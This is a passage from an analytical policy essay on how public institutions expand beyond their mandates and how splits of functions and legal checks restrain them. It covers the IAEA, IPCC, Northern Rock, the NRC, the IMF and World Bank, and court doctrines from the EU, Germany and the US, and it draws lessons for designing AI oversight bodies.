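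Only the IAEA's Board of Governors can formally find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. On June 12, 2025, it did so for Iran, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, after a critical report from the agency's staff. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of supplying the pretext, although its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The staff had reported and left the judgment to governments, but others still treated the report itself as the judgment.

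### From telephone networks to criminal law

Technical agencies can also start to judge by moving into a new subject. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that allocates radio frequencies and sets standards for telephone and data networks. *Breaking Bad?*, by Hofmann and Pawlak, describes how the ITU developed a large cybersecurity program that put it in competition with the Council of Europe, the human rights organization behind the main treaty on cybercrime. Under an ITU project in Africa, experts wrote guidelines that regional organizations used to draft model laws on data protection, electronic transactions and cybercrime.

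The Council of Europe objected that governments had not formally negotiated these texts and that the ITU lacked competence in criminal justice. Hofmann and Pawlak attribute the expansion to capable secretariats and think the arguments over principle were secondary to the rivalry between the organizations. That explanation omits a UN summit's request in 2005 that the ITU lead international work on confidence and security in the use of information technology. In 2010 the ITU's members told it to concentrate on the technical and development side and to leave cybercrime law to governments. The project still produced a model law on computer crime for southern Africa in 2013. Since 2015 the ITU has also published an index that scores countries on their cybersecurity, partly on whether they have laws against cybercrime.

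UNESCO's work on bioethics raises the same question of who took the initiative. The Graduate Institute's research project *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics* tests the hypothesis that enterprising officials best explain how UNESCO and the World Health Organization moved into the field. UNESCO's member states adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics in 2005, so governments approved the main products even if officials began the work.

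### How the climate panel avoids prescribing

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988 to assess climate research, has resisted this pull better than the other bodies. Its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing any, an aim that Ho and colleagues wanted an AI commission to borrow. This rule depends on the IPCC's procedures. Governments approve the outline of each report. Several hundred scientists, whom the IPCC does not pay, then assess published studies and do no new research for it. Outside experts and governments review the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, so oil exporters could block a recommendation to tax carbon. The authors can reject any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, such as a denial of warming.

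The rule faced a serious test after the 1992 UN climate treaty committed its members to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without defining the word. The IPCC was the obvious body to define it. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC wrote that science can supply evidence for deciding what is dangerous, but that the decision is a value judgment to be made through a political process. In 2015 governments set the temperature goals themselves in the Paris Agreement and asked the IPCC what limiting warming to 1.5°C would involve.

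In 2018 the IPCC reported that in typical scenarios limiting warming to 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners presented this as a twelve-year deadline to save the climate, and at that December's UN climate talks the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. The IPCC had kept to its rule against prescribing policy, but others treated its findings as a judgment about what governments should do.

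One drawback of the procedures is that governments can cut material from a summary. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. The rule also leaves some value judgments in place. Critics argue that scenarios relying on large-scale carbon removal later in the century made slow emissions cuts today look more acceptable than they are.

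### Why the inspectors began to judge and the panel did not

| Body | What a finding concerns | Who acts on it | How the work widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | One attack, and since 2018 its perpetrator | Member governments; the Security Council, often deadlocked | Two-thirds vote |
| IAEA | One state's nuclear material | Board of Governors; the Security Council | Existing powers, then each state's consent |
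| ITU | One country's cybersecurity | Governments, if they choose | Staff projects and members' resolutions |
| IPCC | The world's climate | Governments, through the UN climate treaty | Consensus of all members |

The OPCW is the best comparison, because its circumstances changed while its charter, laboratories and most of its staff stayed the same. As long as the Joint Investigative Mechanism named perpetrators, the OPCW's inspectors only reported whether an attack had happened. Seven months after that body closed, member states gave the OPCW the job of naming perpetrators. This suggests that fact-finding bodies start judging more because no one else is doing it than because their charters are loosely worded. The IPCC has never been in this position, because governments hold UN climate talks almost every year, though the talks may be slow.

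Whether a finding reads as a judgment also depends on its subject. An OPCW report concerns a particular attack, and the treaty bans all use of chemical weapons, so a finding that they were used already implies that someone broke a rule, as the lead reading above the legal limit did. The IPCC describes the whole planet, and the climate treaty gave it no limit to measure against. After governments set one in Paris, people read the IPCC's next report much more like a verdict.

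Staffing probably plays a part too. The IPCC's permanent secretariat in Geneva is very small, and its authors return to their universities when a report is finished, so few careers depend on finding it new tasks. But because only one body resisted, it is impossible to say how much each of these features contributed.

An AI testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examines one named company's model at a time, so it is more like the chemical weapons inspectors than the climate panel. A legal limit on dangerous capabilities would make it even more like the inspectors, unless the same law made another body responsible for acting on the results.

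## Functions that were split apart and then rejoined

Governments have often split a job between two bodies to make each responsible for its part, but some splits have lasted much longer than others. Britain moved bank supervision out of its central bank in 1998 and moved most of it back in 2013. The United States separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1975, and since 2025 the White House has been bringing the two closer together. The IMF and the World Bank have stayed separate since 1944, although much of their work overlaps.

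### Britain's three authorities

In May 1997 Gordon Brown, the new Chancellor, gave the Bank of England control of interest rates and announced two weeks later that it would lose bank supervision. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over that job in June 1998 and later regulated insurers and securities firms too.

Large firms had begun to combine banking, insurance and share dealing, and a single regulator could supervise the whole of such a firm. The Bank's record as a supervisor was also poor. BCCI, an international bank, closed in 1991 with heavy losses for its depositors, and Barings became insolvent in 1995 through one trader's unauthorized dealing in Singapore. Some economists worried about a conflict of interest, since a central bank that supervises banks might keep interest rates low to protect those it had supervised too loosely.

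The Treasury, the Bank and the FSA set out who did what in a memorandum, which they revised in March 2006. The FSA supervised individual firms, the Bank looked after the financial system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for legislation and for decisions to put public money at risk.

A run on Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, tested the arrangement in 2007. The lender raised most of its money from other financial firms instead of savers, and in August those firms stopped lending. The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, reconstructed what followed in its *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, published in January 2008. At 8:30 pm on Thursday, September 13, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The authorities finished negotiating the terms that night and announced them at 7 am on Friday. Long queues of savers formed outside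 the branches that day, and the run continued until Monday, when the government guaranteed their deposits. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

### The questions that fell between them

The committee found that the arrangements had no clear leadership structure and no strategy for communicating with the public. It thought the authorities should have completed and announced the support operation within hours of deciding on it, but they took days. Their deputies had not planned how to announce a deposit guarantee, the step that ended the run.

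Nor could anyone take over a bank that was failing but not yet bankrupt. Ordinary insolvency law would have frozen savers' accounts while an administrator sorted out the debts. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) notes that the authorities found gaps in the law when they rehearsed a bank failure together in 2004, but had not closed them by 2007. The Treasury also left Northern Rock's directors to run the search for a buyer, which it regarded as their job, while more and more public money was at risk. It nationalized the company in February 2008.

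It was also unclear who should notice that a lender depended on markets that could close overnight. The FSA examined the lender, and the Bank of England examined the markets. The memorandum made the Bank responsible for the stability of the whole system, but no statute did, and the Bank could not make a lender change its business. When the Treasury proposed reforms in 2009, the committee complained that many bodies now had formal responsibility for financial stability, where previously none had, and that it was still unclear who could take decisions in a crisis (MPA, *Treasury calls for clearer responsibilities*).

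These gaps do not prove that the split itself was a mistake. The committee mostly blamed Northern Rock's directors, said that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty", and opposed dismantling the three-way arrangement. It wanted a single authority to handle failing banks, but not the FSA, because it thought regulation needed "creative tension". Ireland had put its financial regulator inside its central bank, and its banks still collapsed in 2008.

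Parliament closed the worst gap with the Banking Act 2009, while the three bodies were still separate. Under the Act, the FSA decided whether a bank was failing, the Bank of England chose what to do with it, and the Treasury approved any use of public money. In March 2009, the authorities used the new powers to sell most of the Dunfermline Building Society, a Scottish mortgage lender, over a weekend without a run.

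The government that took office in 2010 still abolished the FSA, because it wanted the central bank to have the leading role. On April 1, 2013 the Bank of England regained responsibility for the soundness of banks and large insurers, while a new Financial Conduct Authority took over the rules on how firms treat customers. The reform reunited central banking with bank supervision, but it also separated the supervision of soundness from the supervision of conduct, which the FSA had combined.

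### Dividing the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission because its duties conflicted. The commission produced nuclear weapons, and a 1954 law made it responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. In the 1960s, more and more critics said the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and reactor sites were too weak. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account of its origins, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it.

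According to *Atomic Fission*, an official history (Wellock and Boyle 2025), President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. On January 19, 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and another new agency took over research and promotion. The second agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The Atomic Energy Commission's habits persisted at the NRC. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) points out that four of the first five NRC commissioners had experience at the old agency. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, President Carter's inquiry found that the earlier promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. Presidents also influenced the commission through their choice of chairman. Carter replaced Joseph Hendrie after the accident, and Ronald Reagan brought him back in 1981, which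 observers saw as a reaction to slow licensing. But both successor agencies survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s, and the basic division of duties lasted for half a century.

Critics of the NRC came to blame its narrow mandate for the nuclear industry's decline. They argue that the regulator is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for new power plants, so it has little reason to accept even a small risk. President Trump made this case in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025). By its count, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The order also points out that other energy sources carry risks, such as pollution. A regulator that considers only radiation cannot weigh a safer reactor against the coal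 plant a utility might build instead.

The decline had other causes, however. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, construction costs rose, and utilities canceled many reactors that already had permits. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026), attributes the small number of new plants to cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. He describes the current reforms as an experiment to find out whether regulation was really the obstacle.

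### How a safety mission came to include enabling

The NRC's mission changed in three steps within a year.

| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Congress, in the ADVANCE Act | Regulation must be efficient and must not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits |
| January 2025 | The commission | The NRC protects safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology |
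| May 2025 | President Trump | The mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" |

Congress made the smallest change, telling the NRC to put the new wording in its mission statement while remaining consistent with the 1974 act. NRC lawyers concluded in *Mission Statement Update Options* (Ezell, Gamin and colleagues, 2024) that the NRC was still an independent regulator with no promotional role. Congress had removed language from an early draft of the bill that would have added improving "the general welfare" to the mission. Some outside groups wanted the NRC to count the harm from fossil fuel plants that utilities build when it refuses a reactor, but the lawyers thought that considering such wider costs and benefits would be outside its statutory authority.

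The commissioners, three Democrats and two Republicans, then wrote their own mission statement. The NRC had previously described its job as licensing and regulating the use of radioactive materials to protect the public. It now said that it protects the public by enabling the "safe and secure" use and deployment of nuclear technology. The commissioners could say that "safe and secure" limits the whole sentence, but deployment had become part of how the NRC describes its job.

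Congress had told the NRC not to restrict nuclear power unnecessarily. The executive order turned that limit into a goal by telling the agency to facilitate nuclear power, "just as the Congress directed". It also instructed the NRC to weigh the economic and national security benefits in its licensing decisions, which is close to what the agency's lawyers had ruled out seven months earlier. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), a report to Congress, explains how staff built the order into their guidance. Safety is still the "North Star", but staff must also consider what can go right.

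The 2024 change, if it is growth at all, is delegated expansion because Congress ordered it. The 2025 change is delegated expansion only if the president can speak for the principal. Congress wrote the statute, and an executive order cannot amend it, but the president can now remove the people who interpret it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had removed a sitting NRC commissioner, although the 1974 act allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Geiger reports that the Supreme Court has since affirmed, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies. More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left during 2025, including the general counsel, whose successor came from the Department of Energy.

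The regulator and the promoter are still separate agencies, but they work much more closely together. Camacho reports that an Energy Department lawyer sits on the committee that steers the NRC's reform, and that draft rules become public only after the White House agrees to them. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies use an earlier authorization from the Energy Department or the Department of War to support an application for a commercial reactor. Applicants must explain any differences in design or site, and Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC will still evaluate safety independently. How independent those evaluations are will depend on whether the NRC is willing to reject a design that the Energy Department has approved.

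Former NRC commissioners and senior staff discussed the changes at a private meeting in February 2026, which Bowen and Ponangi (2026) summarize in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*. One participant warned that companies could end up choosing their own regulator. Another saw no immediate danger but thought current decisions could cause problems later. Several thought the public would stop accepting nuclear power if it lost trust in the NRC, which would defeat the purpose of the reform. The summary does not identify the speakers, and they were naturally attached to the agency they had run. Ho Nieh, the current chairman, argues that enabling nuclear power means matching regulations to actual risks and is "not a shortcut". The NRC has become faster, finishing its licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026, 21 months ahead of schedule. Finding out whether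 it has also become less careful will take years of operating experience.

### Two institutions with overlapping loans

The founders of the IMF and the World Bank also wanted to avoid concentrating power. Kranke (2017) recounts in *The Politics of Collaborative Global Governance* that Harry Dexter White, the American official who led the planning, thought it prudent to split the tasks between two bodies. The delegates at Bretton Woods expected the institutions to work in harmony and wrote no special rules for their dealings with each other.

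The IMF was meant to make short-term loans, and the World Bank was meant to pay for long-term projects such as dams and roads. That distinction weakened after the oil price shocks of the 1970s, when many countries needed money for several years and had to change their economic policies to repay it. The IMF began offering longer loans tied to structural reforms in 1974. In 1980 the World Bank began lending to support policy reform as well as particular projects. Both institutions were then advising the same finance ministries on taxes, prices and trade, and could give them conflicting advice.

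The dispute peaked in 1988, when the World Bank announced large loans to Argentina although the IMF was not satisfied with the country's policies. In March 1989 the heads of the two institutions signed an agreement known as the Concordat. It gave the IMF primary responsibility for broad economic policy, such as exchange rates and government budgets, and the World Bank primary responsibility for development strategy and the reform of particular sectors. Each was to consult the other before advising on matters outside its area. In 2007, after an outside review, managers added a Joint Management Action Plan, which asked the teams working on each country to agree on priorities and divide the work.

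These agreements reduced open conflict but produced little joint work in newer fields. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Collaboration with the World Bank on Macro-Structural Issues* (2020) examined pilot projects in which IMF staff covered inequality, gender, energy and climate, and structural reforms. The IMF had hoped to use the World Bank's expertise instead of building up its own. Staff consulted one another informally, but in-depth cooperation was rare, and the evaluators judged the IMF's hopes over-optimistic. The division of labor therefore prevented less duplication than its designers had expected.

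Cooperation went much deeper on countries' debts and financial systems. The two institutions have jointly assessed financial sectors since 1999 and have used a common method since 2005 to judge whether poor countries can repay their debts. The evaluators attributed this success to clear messages from member governments, well-defined roles, benefits for both organizations, and procedures that staff adapted over time. They saw no strong case for another general agreement to replace those of 1989 and 2007, and preferred separate arrangements for particular priorities.

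Kranke drew on 95 interviews with officials and others involved to explain why the rest of the cooperation was "half-hearted". He concluded that member governments expect the two institutions to work together but also to remain distinct. Regular cooperation makes them more alike, so they cooperate where they must and announce symbolic reforms to show how they differ. If he is right, part of the duplication comes from the pressure to stay narrow. An institution looks redundant if it borrows all its expertise on a subject from the other, but developing its own looks like mandate creep.

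### What kept a division in place

The drawbacks of a split are usually easier to see than its benefits. Television viewers could watch the queues outside Northern Rock, but nobody can identify an accident that was prevented because the nuclear regulator had no reactors to promote. This helps politicians who want to rejoin functions, especially after a failure. The best evidence for splitting them is that the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, lost the trust even of people who wanted more of it.

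Splits lasted longer when each body could complete its own decisions. The NRC could grant or refuse a license without the Energy Department, and the IMF could make a loan without the World Bank. Saving Northern Rock, by contrast, required combining the FSA's knowledge of the lender, the Bank of England's cash and the Treasury's guarantee within a few days. That three-way split had lasted nine years partly because no bank run had tested it. The Dunfermline case suggests that even urgent decisions can be divided between bodies if the law fixes the order in which they act.

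The people with power over both bodies also had to want them separate. In 1974 both sides of the nuclear debate supported the split. By 2025 the president and many investors in new reactors regarded the separate regulator as the obstacle, and legal protections for its commissioners did not stop him. In Britain an ordinary act of Parliament was enough to abolish the FSA. The split between the IMF and the World Bank has survived decades of complaints about overlap because merging them would require governments to rewrite two treaties.

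If a testing institute found that a model already in use was dangerous, a regulator might have the power to withdraw it while a ministry had to deal with the hospitals that relied on it. Separate AI bodies would then face the same problem Britain did. Their founding laws would need to specify who decides first and what happens if the others disagree.

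## Legal tools that hold an institution to its purpose

A founding law can give each decision to one body, but this does little good unless someone can stop a body that exceeds its authority. Courts sometimes do this by annulling acts that an institution's charter does not allow. Founders can also write limits that work without a judge, such as an end date or a ban on spending money on a particular subject. These tools differ most in who may use them and in what kind of behavior they can detect.

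### Necessary powers and new subjects

In September 1948, gunmen from an extremist Zionist group killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted to claim compensation from the government responsible, but its Charter did not mention such claims. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring one anyway, and the court answered in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that it could.

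The judges reasoned from the work the UN had to do. It sent people on dangerous missions, and the foreign ministries of its 58 members could not pursue each claim together. If an envoy had to rely on his own government for protection, he would be less independent of it. The UN therefore had the power to bring claims itself, "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". Lawyers use the term *implied powers* for powers that a charter doesn't mention but that follow from the tasks it sets.

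The test separates the means of doing an assigned task from a new task, at least in clear cases. On Haas's view, an AI testing body might outgrow its charter through steps such as demanding access to models or setting the passing mark. The demand for access could probably be justified as an implied power. Setting the passing mark would be harder to justify, because the body can test models without one.

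In 1993, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted to ask the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal, given its effects on health and the environment. A specialized UN agency may put a legal question to the Court only if the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The Court found, by eleven votes to three, that it could not answer because the WHO's question fell outside that scope, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*.

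In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice held that the legality of using nuclear weapons was outside the WHO's mandate. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the Court accepted that these allow it to study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But the injuries would be the same whether or not an attack was legal, so the WHO did not need to know about legality to do its job. The last function, which allows "all necessary action" toward the organization's objective, did not bring the question within its scope either. Under the *principle of speciality*, the Court explained, an international organization has only the powers that states gave it for a particular purpose, whereas states have a general competence.

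The judges also considered the wider UN system, in which other bodies deal with war and disarmament. If an agency could take up the legality of a weapon merely by showing that the weapon affected its objectives, the idea of a specialized agency would mean almost nothing. That objection would apply equally to the IMF's macro-critical test, which covers any subject that significantly affects economic stability. The Court added that a majority vote cannot validate an act that exceeds an agency's powers.

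The ruling limited the WHO, but the Court still answered a similar question from the General Assembly on the same day. The WHO has kept to health effects since then. In May 2025 its members voted 84 to 14, with 28 abstentions, to update its old studies of nuclear war (Fletcher, 2025, *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*). The draft of the World Health Assembly's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) calls for a progress report in 2029 and does not address legality. Britain, France and others still objected that the work would duplicate a UN study, so limiting the WHO to health effects did not settle which body should do the work.

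This tool is weak because only UN organs and agencies with the General Assembly's authorization can ask for an opinion, and the opinion doesn't bind anyone. In the dispute over whether chemical weapons inspectors may name perpetrators, the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the OPCW's Conference or its Executive Council to seek an opinion, but Russia could not do so alone. The majority that had just voted for the new power had no reason to ask whether the vote was lawful. The 1996 opinion would have helped Russia on the point about majorities, and it would have helped the OPCW's supporters less than they might expect, because the Court did not treat a contested vote as proof that members agreed on how to read their treaty.

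### Conferred powers in the European Union

The European Union has a stronger version of the same rule and a court that can enforce it. Under the principle of *conferral*, the EU may act only where its member states have given it the power in the treaties. Member governments and the main EU institutions can ask the Court of Justice to annul an act without showing that it harmed them, but individuals and companies must usually show that the act concerns them directly.

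In 2000 the Court annulled a near-total EU ban on tobacco advertising. The legislature had relied on its power to improve the single market, but the ban covered items such as ashtrays and parasols in cafés, which had little to do with trade between countries. Germany, which had voted against the ban, brought the case. The EU passed a narrower ban in 2003, and the Court upheld it. Conferral therefore made the legislature narrow the ban to fit the treaty, but it did not stop the EU from regulating tobacco advertising.

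An older case limits the powers an institution may delegate. In the 1950s Europe was short of scrap metal, and the High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community made all steel companies share the extra cost of importing it. Two private agencies in Brussels worked out how much each company owed. When the Italian steelmaker Meroni did not pay, the High Authority ordered it to, and the company sued. Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, used the Court's newly opened archives to show that Meroni's complaints went beyond accounting. The company also objected that big steel companies dominated the agencies and that the levy was ruining smaller ones.

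In 1958 the Court annulled both payment orders and went further than the company had asked, holding that an institution may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can review against objective criteria. Delegating a wide discretion "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility" (judgment quoted in Patrin 2021). A company can challenge an agency for applying a formula wrongly, but it can hardly challenge the formula itself if the agency was free to choose it.

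The EU has since set up dozens of agencies, many with powers that lawyers doubted the *Meroni* rule would allow. Britain tested the rule by challenging a 2012 law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to buy them more cheaply later. A comment in the European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) quotes the Court's adviser, Advocate General Jääskinen, on the danger that agencies might become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". He advised the judges to annul ESMA's power because he thought the single-market clause did not support it.

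In January 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict short selling. Its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the conditions that persuaded the judges. ESMA may act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national authorities have failed to deal with it. It must consult a separate risk board, warn the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. The Court concluded that the powers were "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review. Deciding whether markets face a threat to stability still takes a good deal of judgment, so the Court had moved from forbidding discretion to accepting it within set conditions.

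Formal checks can also become very weak. On June 7, 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, sold Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, to a competitor for one euro. Simoncini (2025) notes in *Eroding Meroni* that the European Commission approved the decision in less than an hour. The Commission was supposed to supply the discretion that an agency must not exercise alone, but it could hardly have weighed much in that time. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *ABLV Bank AS, en liquidation v Single Resolution Board* (2025), ruling that the agency may decide on its own not to rescue a failing bank. The Board welcomed the confirmation that no other institution needs to endorse such a decision.

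Suing over a rescue is harder than the doctrine suggests. The Russian bank Sberbank challenged one of the Board's rescue schemes and lost in May 2025. In *Case C‑791/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scheme as a preparatory act that nobody can challenge. The Commission's endorsement is binding, as Mondaq's *No Standing Without Direct Legal Effect* explains, but it did not concern Sberbank directly enough to give the bank standing. A claimant therefore has to challenge the endorsement, which may have taken minutes, and cannot challenge the experts' decision.

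Legislators have steadily delegated more powers to ESMA while *Meroni* remained good law. Gide's *ESMA and the December 2025 package proposal*, a law firm's analysis, notes that ESMA had no direct supervision of financial firms when it was founded in 2010. It gained credit rating agencies in 2011, trade repositories in 2012 and sustainability rating providers in 2024. According to ESMA (2026), the Commission now wants it to supervise large trading venues, clearing houses, securities depositories and crypto companies as well. *Some of ESMA's empowerments need further framing, legal service says* (Roux, 2026) reports that in May 2026 lawyers for the Council, where member governments sit, advised that the new powers could be lawful if legislators limited them more tightly. The rule against delegating discretion influences how legislators write each new power but has not stopped them from adding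 more.

### The German court and the bond purchases

The EU treaties leave economic policy mainly to national governments and give monetary policy to the European Central Bank (ECB) for the euro countries. Large purchases of government bonds affect both, so opponents argued that the ECB had exceeded its mandate.

The first case arose from the ECB's announcement in September 2012, during the euro crisis, that it was ready to buy the bonds of troubled countries that accepted reform programs. The announcement alone brought those countries' borrowing costs down, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the plan. Peter Gauweiler, a German member of parliament, and many others challenged the plan in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which lets voters argue that an EU body has taken powers their parliament never gave away. That court referred questions to the Court of Justice for the first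 time.

In *Gauweiler* (2015) the Court of Justice sided with the ECB. It classified a measure by its aims and instruments, so a program that aimed to make interest rate policy work across the euro area was monetary policy even if it also helped governments. Because the ECB makes complicated technical forecasts, the judges allowed it broad discretion and looked mainly for manifest errors. They also required it to give reasons and to do no more than its goal needed. In *Weiss* (2018) the court applied the same test and upheld a much larger program, under which the ECB and national central banks had been buying government bonds since 2015.

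On May 5, 2020, the German court rejected that answer by seven votes to one. It called the *Weiss* review "simply not comprehensible" because the Court of Justice had not asked whether the ECB weighed the side effects of its purchases, for example on savers, house prices and companies that survived only because of cheap credit. The judges reasoned that without such a review, the ECB could extend its own mandate merely by naming a monetary goal. They held that both the ECB and the Court of Justice had acted ultra vires. The German court had never said this of an EU body before. The German central bank had to leave the program after three months unless the ECB showed that the purchases were proportionate.

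The ruling had little practical effect. In June 2020 the ECB's governors discussed the costs and benefits of the program, and the ECB let the German central bank share internal documents with the government and parliament. Both declared themselves satisfied by early July, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the court refused to order further action. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany over the ruling in June 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law. The ceiling on the separate pandemic program, which the ruling did not cover, rose from €750 billion in March 2020 to €1,850 billion by December 2020.

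The ruling affected how the ECB explains its decisions. The bank's 2021 strategy made proportionality assessments a regular part of its policy decisions, which makes its choices easier to criticize, though not necessarily different. Review by national courts also has a drawback for a body with many members, since each country's highest court could interpret the common mandate in its own way. In October 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution, in a dispute over Poland's courts that was unrelated to bonds. An international AI body would face the same risk if national judges could each decide how far its charter reached.

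### Who reads an American statute

American courts have several ways to hold an agency to its statute. In theory Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power, and since 1928 the Supreme Court has required a law to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test has very little force. The Court has struck down laws under it in only two cases, both in 1935, and in June 2025 it voted 6–3 to reject the latest challenge, which concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service.

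The *major questions doctrine* has mattered more. Under it, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, banned many evictions, relying on a 1944 law that allowed measures such as fumigation and pest control. It reasoned, plausibly, that evicted tenants move in with other people, crowding spreads the virus, and infected people cross state lines. In August 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the ban, partly because the same reasoning would have let the agency order free grocery deliveries to the sick. The Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which limited how the environmental regulator could cut power plants' emissions.

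Until *Loper Bright* (2024), judges in ordinary cases accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if the reading was reasonable, a rule set by *Chevron* in 1984. In 2013 the Court extended the rule even to laws that set the limits of an agency's own authority, so agencies partly judged their own mandates. In *Loper Bright*, fishing companies objected when the federal fisheries service made them pay for the observers on their boats, because the law did not say who should pay. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Judges must still respect discretion that Congress plainly gave, so a law that allows an agency to take "appropriate" measures leaves it much discretion.

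The largest test came in February 2026, over tariffs. A 1977 law on economic emergencies lets the president "regulate" imports, and President Trump used it to impose duties on goods from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this power does not include tariffs. The statute's long list of powers does not mention duties, and no earlier president had used it for tariffs in almost half a century. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, so their view that it also applies to emergency laws did not have a majority. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

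The ruling had an immediate effect because the tariffs were unlawful without that statute. The president then turned from an open-ended power to a 1974 trade law that limits such duties to 15 percent and to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The case reached the Court because five small businesses and twelve states had sued, and importers could show harm with their customs bills. Most forms of mandate growth do not produce such clear victims. An ordinary home buyer who objected to the Fed's purchases of mortgage bonds would have even less chance of a hearing than the former AIG shareholders had.

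### Dismissing the people who interpret the mandate

Congress also tried to keep some agencies within their statutes by protecting their leaders from dismissal. Commissioners can refuse an instruction that the statute does not support if the president can dismiss them only for serious misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld such protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935.

The Supreme Court overruled that decision on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that, in the majority's view, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who use it. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them. The ruling concerned only one commission, but dozens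 of agencies have similar protections against dismissal, and the report describes these protections as "on precarious legal footing". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues licenses, is probably among those agencies.

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep the protection for the Federal Reserve. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, over allegations of mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on a tradition of independent national banks that goes back to 1791. It held that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond, and that courts can review the grounds for dismissal and keep the governor in office meanwhile. A new AI agency would have no comparable tradition to rely on. An agency that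 only tested models and published results might escape the rule in *Slaughter*, since it would not bind anyone, but the Court did not define the limits of executive power.

Protecting commissioners from dismissal was always an indirect safeguard, because a secure commissioner can widen an agency's mandate as easily as guard it. Congress can still act more directly by taking powers back, splitting an agency, or requiring a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. But Justice Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto a law that reduced his own control. A quorum rule can also stop legitimate work. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, could not approve deals above $10 million from 2015 to 2019 because its board lacked a quorum.

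### ICANN's mission clause

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit company in California, coordinates the internet's domain names, including endings such as .com. The US government stopped supervising ICANN in October 2016. Some people feared that ICANN would then police websites, because it could threaten to withdraw a domain name over what its owner published.

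ICANN addressed this in new bylaws with unusually strict wording. They describe its mission in detail and state that ICANN "shall not act outside its Mission". They also forbid it to regulate services that use domain names, or the content of those services, outside that mission. Anyone materially harmed by a breach can complain to a panel of independent arbitrators, whose decision binds ICANN. The panel can review what staff did or failed to do, as well as formal board decisions. Changing the mission requires the approval of three-quarters of the board and of a body that represents users, businesses, governments and technical groups.

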